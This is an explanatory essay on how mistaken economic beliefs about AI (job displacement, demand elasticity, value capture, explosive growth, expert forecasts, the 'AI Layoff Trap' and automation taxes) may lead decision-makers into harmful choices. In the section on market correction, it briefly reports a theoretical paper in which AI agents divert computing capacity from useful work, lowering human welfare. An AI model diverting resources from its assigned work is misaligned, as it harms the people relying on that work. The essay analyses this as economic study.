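# Mistaken economic beliefs among decision-makers and dangerous choices about AI

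## What automation does to jobs, wages and profits: the basic economics

Anyone who makes a large decision about artificial intelligence (AI) relies on an economic model, meaning a set of beliefs about cause and effect used to predict what an economic change will do. Most of these models are never written down. An executive may think that AI lets half the staff do all the work, and a legislator may think that every automated job leaves one more person unemployed. Both are decision-makers, people whose choices bind others, as are large investors, government officials and central bankers. A decision-maker's mistaken model can harm employees, customers or taxpayers. A harmful choice does not prove that the model was mistaken, though, because a well-informed person may make the same choice if the harm falls on someone else.

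### A staff cut and the assumptions behind it

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Block, the American payments company that runs Square and Cash App, announced a cut from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. The company was growing. Its *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* reported gross profit of $2.87 billion for the quarter, 24% more than a year earlier. Dorsey attributed the cut to AI. He wrote that a much smaller team using the company's new tools "can do more and do it better", and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

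The cut makes sense on those grounds only if the tools raise the output of the remaining staff, in programming and in other work, by enough to replace what the 4,000 people leaving did. Demand must also not grow so much as Block gets faster that the company needs those people back, and competition must not force it to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. If any of these assumptions is wrong, Block must be able to rehire before something important breaks.

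Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, said that productivity per engineer had risen 40% since September, and that a risk model which once took a full quarter to build now took a fraction of that time (Estrada, 2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). If each engineer does 1.4 times as much, about 71% of them can do the old work, which would justify a cut of 29%, less than the 40% Block made. The rest has to come from tools that keep improving, as Dorsey expected, from work that Block stops doing, or from people it did not need. Dorsey conceded that Block had over-hired during the pandemic but called that explanation incomplete. Ahuja responded to the over-hiring explanation by citing gross profit per employee, which was near $500,000 in 2019, reached $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. The rise up to 2025 is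 harder to dismiss than the projected one, which is weak evidence because cutting 40% of the staff raises the ratio by two thirds even if nobody works any better.

The cut has not visibly hurt Block. Dorsey said in August that the company was shipping products faster and that other businesses could copy its strategy (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Third-quarter gross profit rose 27% at Cash App and 14% at Square (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*). These results support Dorsey's economic model less than they seem to, because consumer spending was strong and Block's consumer lending had been growing at 69% a year before the cut. Losses on loans and other receivables also rose by 65.6%, but with lending growing that fast, it is impossible to tell from these figures whether having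 fewer staff contributed.

Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). The management scholar Peter Cappelli, in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, attributed some of the talk about AI layoffs to spin: "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear." An executive who expects the share price to rise has a reason to credit AI for a job cut, whatever its real cause.

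### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists mostly analyse automation task by task. In testimony to a US congressional committee, *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, Rinehart (2025) used the example of a truck driver, who also loads and secures cargo, checks paperwork, inspects the vehicle and talks to dispatch. A new technology takes over some of these tasks and changes how the employer arranges the others, but it almost never replaces them all.

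This is why counting the tasks AI could do is a poor way to forecast job losses. One widely used estimate, reviewed in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026), is that about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and about 19% have at least half exposed. A task is exposed if the software could technically help with it. A worker with exposed tasks could end up busier, better paid or unemployed.

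AI is a substitute for workers when it lowers demand for their labour, and a complement when it raises that demand. The same tool can do either. For example, software that handles truck drivers' paperwork leaves them more hours for driving. If freight then gets cheaper and shippers send much more of it, firms hire more drivers; otherwise, they need fewer.

Higher productivity does not always raise wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a mathematical model of an economy that accumulates AI. In the model, output per worker rises whether AI substitutes for labour or complements it, but wages rise only in some cases. Cheaper production expands output, which raises demand for labour, while displacement lowers that demand by moving tasks from people to machines. When AI and labour are perfect substitutes, the effect of displacement is larger and the wage falls, even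 though average output per worker rises. Decision-makers who assume that workers will earn more because AI makes them more productive are overlooking displacement.

### Why the response of buyers matters

The size of the first force depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) applies this to a single industry, where employment equals the quantity people buy divided by output per worker. In a competitive market, a rise in output per worker lowers the price in proportion, so employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

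Suppose an industry employs 100 people at $100 a day, each making 10 units, with no other costs. It sells 1,000 units a day at $10 each. Automation then doubles each worker's output to 20 units, so the cost of a unit falls to $5.

| What happens to price and demand | Price | Units sold per day | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Price falls, buyers respond strongly (elasticity 1.5) | $5 | 2,828 | 141 |
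| Price falls, buyers respond in proportion (elasticity 1) | $5 | 2,000 | 100 |
| Price falls, buyers respond weakly (elasticity 0.5) | $5 | 1,414 | 71 |
| Firms keep the old price | $10 | 1,000 | 50 |

The technology is the same in every row after the first. Predicting whether the industry would hire 41 people or dismiss 29 therefore requires knowing about the buyers as well as the machine.

The American cotton industry went through both. Bessen reports that over the nineteenth century, output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as many workers. Cloth had been expensive, and as its price fell, more people bought it and used it for more things. Eventually most people had the cloth they wanted. The broadwoven textile industry, which by then included synthetic fibres, employed over 300,000 production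 workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand, with trade adding to it later.

Bessen's formula assumes that every unit still takes some human labour, which is reasonable for power looms but may not be for AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI systems competing with people for positions. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, although Bessen's formula implies that jobs should have been added. Displacement nearly vanished only at elasticities of 4 and 8, where unemployment rose by 0.7 and 0.3 points. AI did about a third of the work in all these cases. The simulation's results probably differ from the formula's because growing firms can also fill their new positions with AI. At an elasticity of 1.5, firms reduced their human workforce more by not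 hiring than by dismissing people, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the loss.

### Who keeps the gain

The last row of the table also shows how cutting jobs can raise profits. Firms that keep the price at $10 save $1,000 a day in wages for every ten workers they drop, or $5,000 a day in all, which they keep as profit. If competition pushes the price to $5, the savings go to buyers instead. If a single supplier of the automation can charge $4,000 a day for it, the firms are left with $1,000. Economists use the term value capture for how the gain from a technology is divided among its makers, the firms that use it, workers and consumers.

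An investor can therefore be right that AI will create enormous value and still lose all the money they lend to a company that competition forces to pass that value on to customers. An executive can make the same mistake by treating lower wage costs as a permanent addition to profit when every rival is about to buy the same tool.

### New tasks and slow adjustment

Automation has also come with new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this reinstatement: new tasks in which people have the advantage raise demand for labour and labour's share of income. Reinstatement is not automatic, and they attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40% if no new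 tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not a forecast. Every decision-maker also makes an assumption about how strong reinstatement will be, usually without noticing.

All of this takes time. Rinehart recalled that US factories began to electrify in the 1890s, that electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and that the change took another 20 years to complete. Manufacturers had perfected layouts for steam and were reluctant to abandon them for something only slightly better at first. Firms adopting AI face similar costs of reorganising and retraining, and measured productivity can stall or fall before it rises. Flat productivity figures in the early years are therefore consistent with either a small or a very large eventual effect, which is one reason expert forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ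 so widely.

Slow adjustment can still hurt many workers, even while total national employment stays level. Most of the studies that Fruits and Stout review, which cover the period up to 2025, found little economy-wide displacement. But one that used payroll records found employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations about 16% below trend, while employment of senior workers held steady. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, doubts that automation must bring mass unemployment but expects it to push workers into new industries that need different skills.

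### The lump-of-labour belief, and where the usual reply stops working

The lump-of-labour belief is that the amount of work to be done is fixed, so a job taken by one worker or machine is lost to another. Governments have based employment policy on it more than once. In a 2020 podcast from ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, Bessen described a closely related belief as a "basic misconception", in which people see a machine take over a task and immediately conclude that less work remains for humans. The table shows the flaw in this reasoning. The amount of cloth, freight or software that people want depends partly on the price.

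The usual reply is the stronger claim that new work for people will always appear. This requires the further premise that people keep an advantage in some tasks, though the advantage can be comparative rather than absolute. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because each hour the lawyer spends typing is an hour not spent on legal work. In the same way, people would keep some work even if AI were better at all of it, as long as AI's time was scarce.

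*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens when that scarcity fades. It assumes that computing power grows without limit and that we have artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. If the economy could not grow without some task that only people did, such as maintaining the power supply, the limited number of people would hold back growth even as computing power expanded. The task would become more valuable until it was profitable to use computers for it. In the end, machines do at least part of every such task. People may still work, but if the computing needed to replace an hour of someone's labour costs $30, no employer will pay that person more than $30 an hour.

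In Restrepo's model, wages on average end up higher than before AGI, because computing power has other uses and human work that saves some of it is worth paying for. But labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows and its owners collect nearly all the income. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic about wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can get and machines reach it. Wages can also fall well before that point if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds up the capital to employ them.

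So someone can predict that AI will take most paid work without holding the lump-of-labour belief. In Restrepo's model the amount of work grows without limit, but people do a share of it that shrinks towards zero. The history of textiles, steel and cars can't refute that prediction, because the machines in those industries couldn't also do the jobs that displaced workers moved into. The prediction is also little guide to the next few years, when AI can do some tasks well and others badly and firms are still working out which.

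### The choices at issue

A dangerous AI choice is a decision about building, funding, deploying or governing AI that adds materially to the risk of severe or hard-to-reverse harm. Most bad business decisions don't meet this definition, and Block's cut probably doesn't either, whatever its economic merits. Ahuja said managers planned it so that the platforms would stay reliable and the staff who handle compliance and risk would be kept. The cut might have met the definition if managers had dismissed those staff because they believed AI could replace them. Five kinds of choice meet it more clearly, and each can follow from an economic belief.

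- An AI company, or a government backing one, neglects safety in a race. It may do so because it expects a first-mover prize, the extra gain from reaching very capable AI before its rivals.
- A firm or public agency hands over work without adequate oversight, having taken AI's success at some tasks in a job as proof that it can do the whole job.
- Employers make cuts that are hard to reverse. A company can usually hire programmers again, but a profession that stops taking on juniors will lack experienced people ten years later.
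- Lenders and AI companies build up fragile borrowing, with debts that they can repay only if AI's makers capture most of its value, and soon.
- Governments fail to prepare for job loss because they trust that new work will appear in time. The harm could reach beyond income: Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, takes up the argument that people whose labour nobody needs may also lose their influence over how society is run.

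## When an economic belief about AI can be called a mistake

Each of these choices can follow from a forecast. It is hard to call a forecast wrong before the date it concerns, so it is fairer to judge a belief by what its holder could have known at the time. Disagreeing with most economists isn't enough to make a belief mistaken, because economists disagree with each other and the majority may be wrong. Even judged by what they could have known, people make at least four kinds of error about AI.

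### Four kinds of error

An economic belief about AI is most plainly mistaken when it contradicts measured facts. Beliefs about how much AI already helps are especially prone to this error. METR (2026), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, surveyed people on how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI sped them up. An early look at public output also suggested that the highest estimates were too high. An executive makes this error by believing such estimates when the company's own records show no rise in finished work. But measurements go out of date, so a trial of 2025 tools can't refute a claim about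 the tools of late 2026.

A person's beliefs can also contradict each other. Suppose an investor sees a 50% chance of an AI boom with growth of 10% a year, and otherwise expects 2%. The investor should expect 6% on average. If they say they expect 3%, at least one of these numbers is wrong. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) checked economists' forecasts for a subtler contradiction. Someone who thinks that very capable AI may well arrive, and that its effects on growth are highly uncertain, can't be nearly sure about growth overall. Between 11% and 21% of the forecasts failed this test, depending on the question. Some failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted to the answers rather than from the economists' thinking.

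Someone can be consistent, and even right, and still claim more certainty than the evidence allows. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a risk report that covered the danger from AI automating AI research. According to METR's updated review, the report's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR did agree, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so the February conclusion may well have been true.

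The fourth error is to draw a wrong conclusion from a true premise. For example, engineers at AI companies now produce far more code, but it doesn't follow that research there has sped up by the same factor. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and every experiment needs both. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, an experiment takes 0.5/8 + 0.5 = 0.56 of the old time, so researchers run about 1.8 times as many. Even instant coding would only double the number. One participant in the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, raised this limit, saying that their team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Sceptics make the same kind of error when they conclude from flat productivity statistics that AI will never matter much.

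### Honest disagreement and statements made for effect

Two people can avoid all four errors and still disagree, because the evidence is consistent with more than one view. A forecast can also fail without being a mistake. An event with a 14% chance happens about one time in seven, so a person who gave it 14% may have judged the evidence well even if it happens.

Decision-makers also say things they don't believe. If an executive credits AI with a job cut only because investors like to hear it, the statement is false, but the executive's economic model may be fine, and teaching them economics wouldn't help. Milder cases are harder to judge. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version,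 it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. The two versions are compatible, but someone who read only the public one would misjudge how close to 2 Anthropic thought the factor was. Internal documents, where they exist, are therefore better evidence of belief than public statements.

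### What economists and AI experts forecast

The study by Karger and colleagues is the most detailed evidence on how far informed people disagree. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the US economy overall, and then again under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

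- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

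AI counted as having a capability only if it was as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenarios described what AI could do and left open how widely firms would use it. On average, the economists gave the three scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–29, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
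| Annual growth, 2025–29, rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth, 2045–49, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, 2045–49, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Adults working or seeking work, 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

In early 2025, 62.6% of US adults were working or looking for work. In the rapid scenario, that share falls to 55%. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to AI, or about 10 million jobs, and much of the rest to an ageing population. The economists expected unemployment of only 6% in that scenario, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. A politician who watches only the unemployment rate could therefore miss most of the job losses.

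As a group, at least, the economists are consistent in expecting so much progress in AI but only modest economic growth. Their median growth forecasts for the three scenarios are 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighted by the probabilities they gave, these average about 2.5%, which is their overall forecast. They think that AI better than people at most tasks would add about one percentage point to growth.

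Karger and colleagues split the variance (a standard measure of spread) in the economists' forecasts by source. For growth up to 2030, about 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth at a given level of AI, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which level would arrive. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about the share at a given level of AI accounted for 40% of the variance, and disagreement about which level would arrive accounted for 0.2%. So these economists differ far more about the consequences of AI than about its pace. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

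The new result arises partly because the economists think the scenarios would make little difference to growth. The most sceptical quarter gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and the most confident quarter 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by only 0.13 points. If it meant growth of 30% a year, the same move would raise expected growth by nearly 4 points. The result therefore describes people who already expect modest effects, and it can't show why they disagree with people at AI companies who expect enormous ones. Economists may also picture different machines in the rapid scenario, since it has no upper limit and combines office work with robotics. Fewer than 150 of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey.

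People with similar forecasts can still want different policies. Among the public, 57% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with only 14% of economists, although the two groups' forecasts were close. So a choice that looks unwise is weak evidence that the decision-maker's forecast is mistaken.

### What separates Acemoglu from the models of explosive growth

Published estimates differ much more than the medians in that survey. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects scenarios in which the economy grows by 18% or 30% a year.

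Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over by the average saving on each. If tasks worth 5% of output become 14% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.7%. The result is small because Acemoglu judged most of the exposed tasks to be low in value, not yet reliably automatable, or both. Karger and colleagues report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used different inputs, starting from estimates of the tasks that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could do with supporting software. They estimated that AI would add 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure, which is about 0.07 points a year when spread over ten years, but it is still far from explosive growth.

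Explosive growth needs a feedback loop. A common textbook equation is

output = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

where K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is the state of technology. Investment can double the machines but not the workers. With L fixed, twice as many machines yield only 32% more output, so each further machine adds less than the one before. Now suppose that machines can do everything workers do. Doubling the machines then doubles both K and L, and output doubles too. The extra output pays for more machines. If the machines also do research, A rises as well, and growth gets faster over time.

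The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI can do nearly every task, including research, or leaves some essential ones to people. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) identifies human labour as the bottleneck, and notes that even explosive growth would slow once energy or land ran short. Economists haven't agreed on how to put AI into growth equations. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites a review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek in which the possible outcomes include slower growth, or even a shrinking economy.

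Acemoglu estimated the effect of limited automation over one decade, while the explosive models describe what would follow from nearly complete automation, so neither position is a mistake in itself. The mistake is to apply either result without checking that its conditions hold. A finance minister would be mistaken to cite Acemoglu's 0.66% as proof that no future AI could disrupt the economy, as would an investor who relied on 30% growth without asking whether AI can do the last few essential tasks. The minister would also be wrong to take Acemoglu's figure as reassurance about workers, because Acemoglu thought the most plausible outcome was higher productivity with a smaller share of income going to labour.

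### The case that economists and officials are behind

Acemoglu's inputs date from 2024, and the economists in Karger's survey answered before March 2026. Official forecasts assume even less change. The US Congressional Budget Office expects 62.1% of adults to be in the labour force in the late 2040s, almost the same as today and nearly four points above the economists' forecast. If AI has improved faster than these people realised, their analysis may be careful but assume AI that is less capable than what now exists.

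There is good evidence that experts underestimate the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports a survey that covered a METR benchmark. The benchmark measures how long a software task AI can complete with 80% success, based on the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Progress comes in jumps when new models appear, but the forecast was probably too low, because most of the increase expected over eight months happened in less than three weeks.

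The same experts had raised their estimates of AI's impact since 2025, yet their AGI timelines remained long. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI in the survey, AI had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could transform many industries long before meeting that standard.

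AI may also be speeding up its own development, which would be the feedback loop in the explosive models, but within one industry. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks in which METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. It concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the underlying estimate at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.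 If METR is right, forecasters who extend the trend of 2024 and 2025 will underestimate the pace of progress.

People who work at the frontier of AI expect more from it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults and found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected that AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then. The survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to a summary by the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). When the researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median result for US growth in 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. Neither group gave these growth figures as forecasts.

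In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This fits Cunningham's view that the real dispute is about what AI will be able to do. Anthropic's staff have more experience with the newest systems, which is a reason to take their views seriously. But they also work for a company that gains if others believe progress will be fast, and most of them know more about AI than about how hospitals or banks change.

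The economists' reply rests mainly on this last point. In their written explanations to Karger and colleagues, they most often cited the decades it took for electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. On this view, adoption and organisation determine how quickly productivity rises, so faster AI progress changes the forecast only a little. A second panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raises a related doubt about METR's findings, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and more complex work may not speed up as much.

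The reply is strong against anyone who reads a benchmark as a growth forecast, but weaker as a defence of the economists' own numbers. Even in the rapid scenario, which assumes AI that could do most tasks as cheaply and reliably as people, the median economist expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of US work hours in 2030. Such AI could do much of the reorganising that made electrification so slow. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues concede may have pulled forecasts towards the past.

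The economists probably underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve, but it is not yet clear whether they are also wrong about the economy. They did acknowledge their uncertainty. Under the rapid scenario, their combined forecasts imply a chance of about one in seven that fewer than 45% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050. An official who reads only the medians and makes no plans for such an outcome is acting with more certainty than the economists expressed.

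## How a wrong belief could lead to a dangerous choice, and when incentives explain it better

An official who plans only for the median forecast may leave millions of workers without help. A better grasp of economics might not prevent this, because the official may already understand the risk and prefer to spend the money on something that will win votes before the next election.

A harmful choice stems from a mistaken belief if the person would not have made it with a correct economic model. If they would have made it anyway because other people bear the harm, the problem is their incentives. Better information can prevent choices based on mistaken beliefs, but solving an incentive problem requires changing what the decision-maker stands to gain or lose, for example with a tax or a liability rule.

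### The argument in four premises

The claim that mistaken economics leads to dangerous AI choices needs four premises:

1. Decision-makers hold a certain economic model.
2. That model is wrong.
3. With a correct model, they would choose differently.
4. The choice they make adds materially to the risk of severe or hard-to-reverse harm.

All four premises must be true of the same person and the same choice. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument a 24% chance.

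The first premise is doubtful mainly because decision-makers may say things they don't believe, such as attributing a layoff to AI to please investors. A column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raises the possibility that AI leaders have instead come to believe their own marketing, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which is true. Many decisions are also collective. If five board members approve a job cut for five different reasons, no single economic model explains the decision.

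The second premise is hard to establish because the same belief can be right under some conditions and wrong under others. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy whose households differ in skill and wealth. Automation lowers long-run consumption in the model if many workers are exposed to it, retraining goes badly and few people own the machines, but raises it if productivity is higher, ownership is broader and AI complements workers more. So a legislator who expects automation to make people poorer isn't necessarily mistaken, nor is one who expects it to make them richer. Optimists often cite history, such as the claim quoted in Fortune (2026) that the US lost about 1 million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts after the spreadsheet arrived. Like the history of textiles, this example is a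 poor guide to the effects of an AI that could also do the new jobs.

One objection to the fourth premise is that most bad choices get corrected before they do severe harm. For example, a firm that automates too much should lose customers to rivals that kept their staff. Two theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that markets will always make such corrections. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats people's ability to check AI's work as a public good. When people let AI do their thinking, they get less practice, and society becomes slightly less able to catch errors. Competition pushes people to use more AI than they would all prefer, because anyone who holds back alone falls behind. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work, and how much they divert depends on how much they expect other agents to divert. The economy can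 settle in a "bad equilibrium" with less useful production and lower human welfare. The papers show that such harms are possible, but not how likely they are. The overuse of AI in *Cognitive Debt* also comes partly from incentives, so it supports the fourth premise but casts doubt on the third.

People assume the third premise without proof more often than any of the others. If a minister held a false belief, made a choice that fits it, and harm followed, the belief is to blame only if the minister would have acted differently after learning the truth.

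### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) offers the main rival explanation. In its model, all firms know that layoffs shrink their shared market, but they still lay off too many people.

The players are N identical firms that make the same product. At first, people do all the work. The firms then simultaneously choose what share of their tasks to hand over to AI. Each task handed over displaces one worker and saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. Tasks get harder to integrate as the firm automates more of them, so the net gain from each further task shrinks.

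Displaced workers recover part of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend some of their income on the industry's product, while owners, in the basic version, spend none of theirs on it. Automating one more task therefore reduces the whole industry's sales by

d = wage × share of the wage not recovered × share of income spent on the product

If workers recover 30% of a lost wage and spend half their income on the product, every $100 cut from wages removes 100 × 0.7 × 0.5 = $35 of sales. The firms all produce the same amount and sell at the same market price, so each bears an equal share of the loss, d/N.

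If α is the share of tasks a firm has automated and k measures how quickly integration gets harder, then the firm keeps automating until

s − d/N = kα

A single owner of all the firms would count the whole loss and stop automating earlier, where s − d = kα. The excess automation is the difference between the two values of α, which is d(1 − 1/N)/k.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that there are 20 firms, and that replacing one worker saves $30,000 a year and destroys $40,000 of demand. The firm that does it bears a twentieth of the lost demand, or $2,000, and comes out $28,000 ahead. The firms as a group lose $10,000. If each firm is deciding whether to replace one worker, its annual profit changes as follows:

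| | The 19 rivals keep their workers | The 19 rivals each replace one |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm keeps its worker** | $0 | −$38,000 |
| **This firm replaces its worker** | +$28,000 | −$10,000 |

The firm is $28,000 better off if it replaces the worker, whatever its rivals do. Economists call such a choice a dominant strategy. All 20 firms therefore make that choice, and each ends up $10,000 worse off than if none had. The owners lose as well as the workers, so this is waste, not just a transfer between them. Teaching the executives about consumer demand wouldn't change their choice, because they have already included the $2,000 in their calculations.

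More competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear the full $40,000 loss, so it would keep the worker. With two firms, each bears $20,000 of the loss from replacing its own worker and still gains $10,000. With 1,000 firms, the gain is $29,960. In an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend and recover income as in the $35 example. With very many firms, the industry automates twice as much as would maximise its joint profit, provided that integration gets hard enough to keep firms from automating everything. More productive AI widens the gap. A firm can take sales from its rivals if its AI produces more than a person does, but when all firms adopt the same AI, these gains cancel out and the extra layoffs remain.

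### Why only a tax on automation works in the model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies and find that only a tax on each automated task removes the excess completely. The example with 20 firms shows why:

- A universal basic income raises every firm's sales whether or not it replaces anyone, so the $28,000 advantage is unchanged. Higher sales can also attract more firms into the industry, which makes the excess larger.
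- A 25% tax on profits cuts the advantage to $21,000, which is still worth taking.
- Retraining reduces the lost demand by helping displaced workers earn again. It narrows the gap, but closes it only if they recover all their lost income.
- Giving workers shares in their firm returns some profit to people who buy the product. They spend only part of it on that product, so this also narrows the gap without closing it.
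- Under a voluntary agreement, each firm gains by breaking its promise, and rivals can't easily see how much it has automated. Even a group that kept its promises would need 16 of the 20 firms before restraint raised its members' combined profit.
- A tax of $38,000 per replacement charges the firm for the loss it imposes on the other 19. Replacing the worker then costs the firm $10,000, exactly what it costs the firms as a group.

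A legal cap on automation, which is not among the six, would also work if the firms were identical and the government knew the right level. In general, a policy has to change what a firm gains from replacing one more worker. A tax creates problems that the model leaves out. For example, a country that taxes automation when others don't may drive it abroad.

### Which assumptions carry the result

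The result depends mainly on the lost demand not being replaced. Wages that firms stop paying become income for their owners, who save more of it than workers do. In an economy without frictions, interest rates would then fall until other people borrowed and spent the extra savings. Total demand would hold up, and there would be no demand-based case for the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this, but reply that interest rates can't restore demand if they are already near zero or if displaced workers can't borrow against future earnings. These replies are plausible, but they come from outside the model, which has one period and no interest rate. A central bank with plenty of room to cut rates could offset at least part of the loss.

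The result also holds only if displaced workers don't recover all their income. If they moved into better-paid jobs, layoffs would increase demand, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely because displaced workers in the past had large and lasting drops in earnings. Falling wages would weaken the incentive to automate, but they would eliminate the excess automation only if they fell close to the cost of AI, which would also leave workers poor.

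The case for the tax also ends if AI becomes so cheap that replacing everyone would maximise even the firms' joint profit, because there is then no excess automation to correct. The remaining problem is that former workers have little income. To address it, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a basic income funded by a tax on profits, although neither measure slowed automation earlier.

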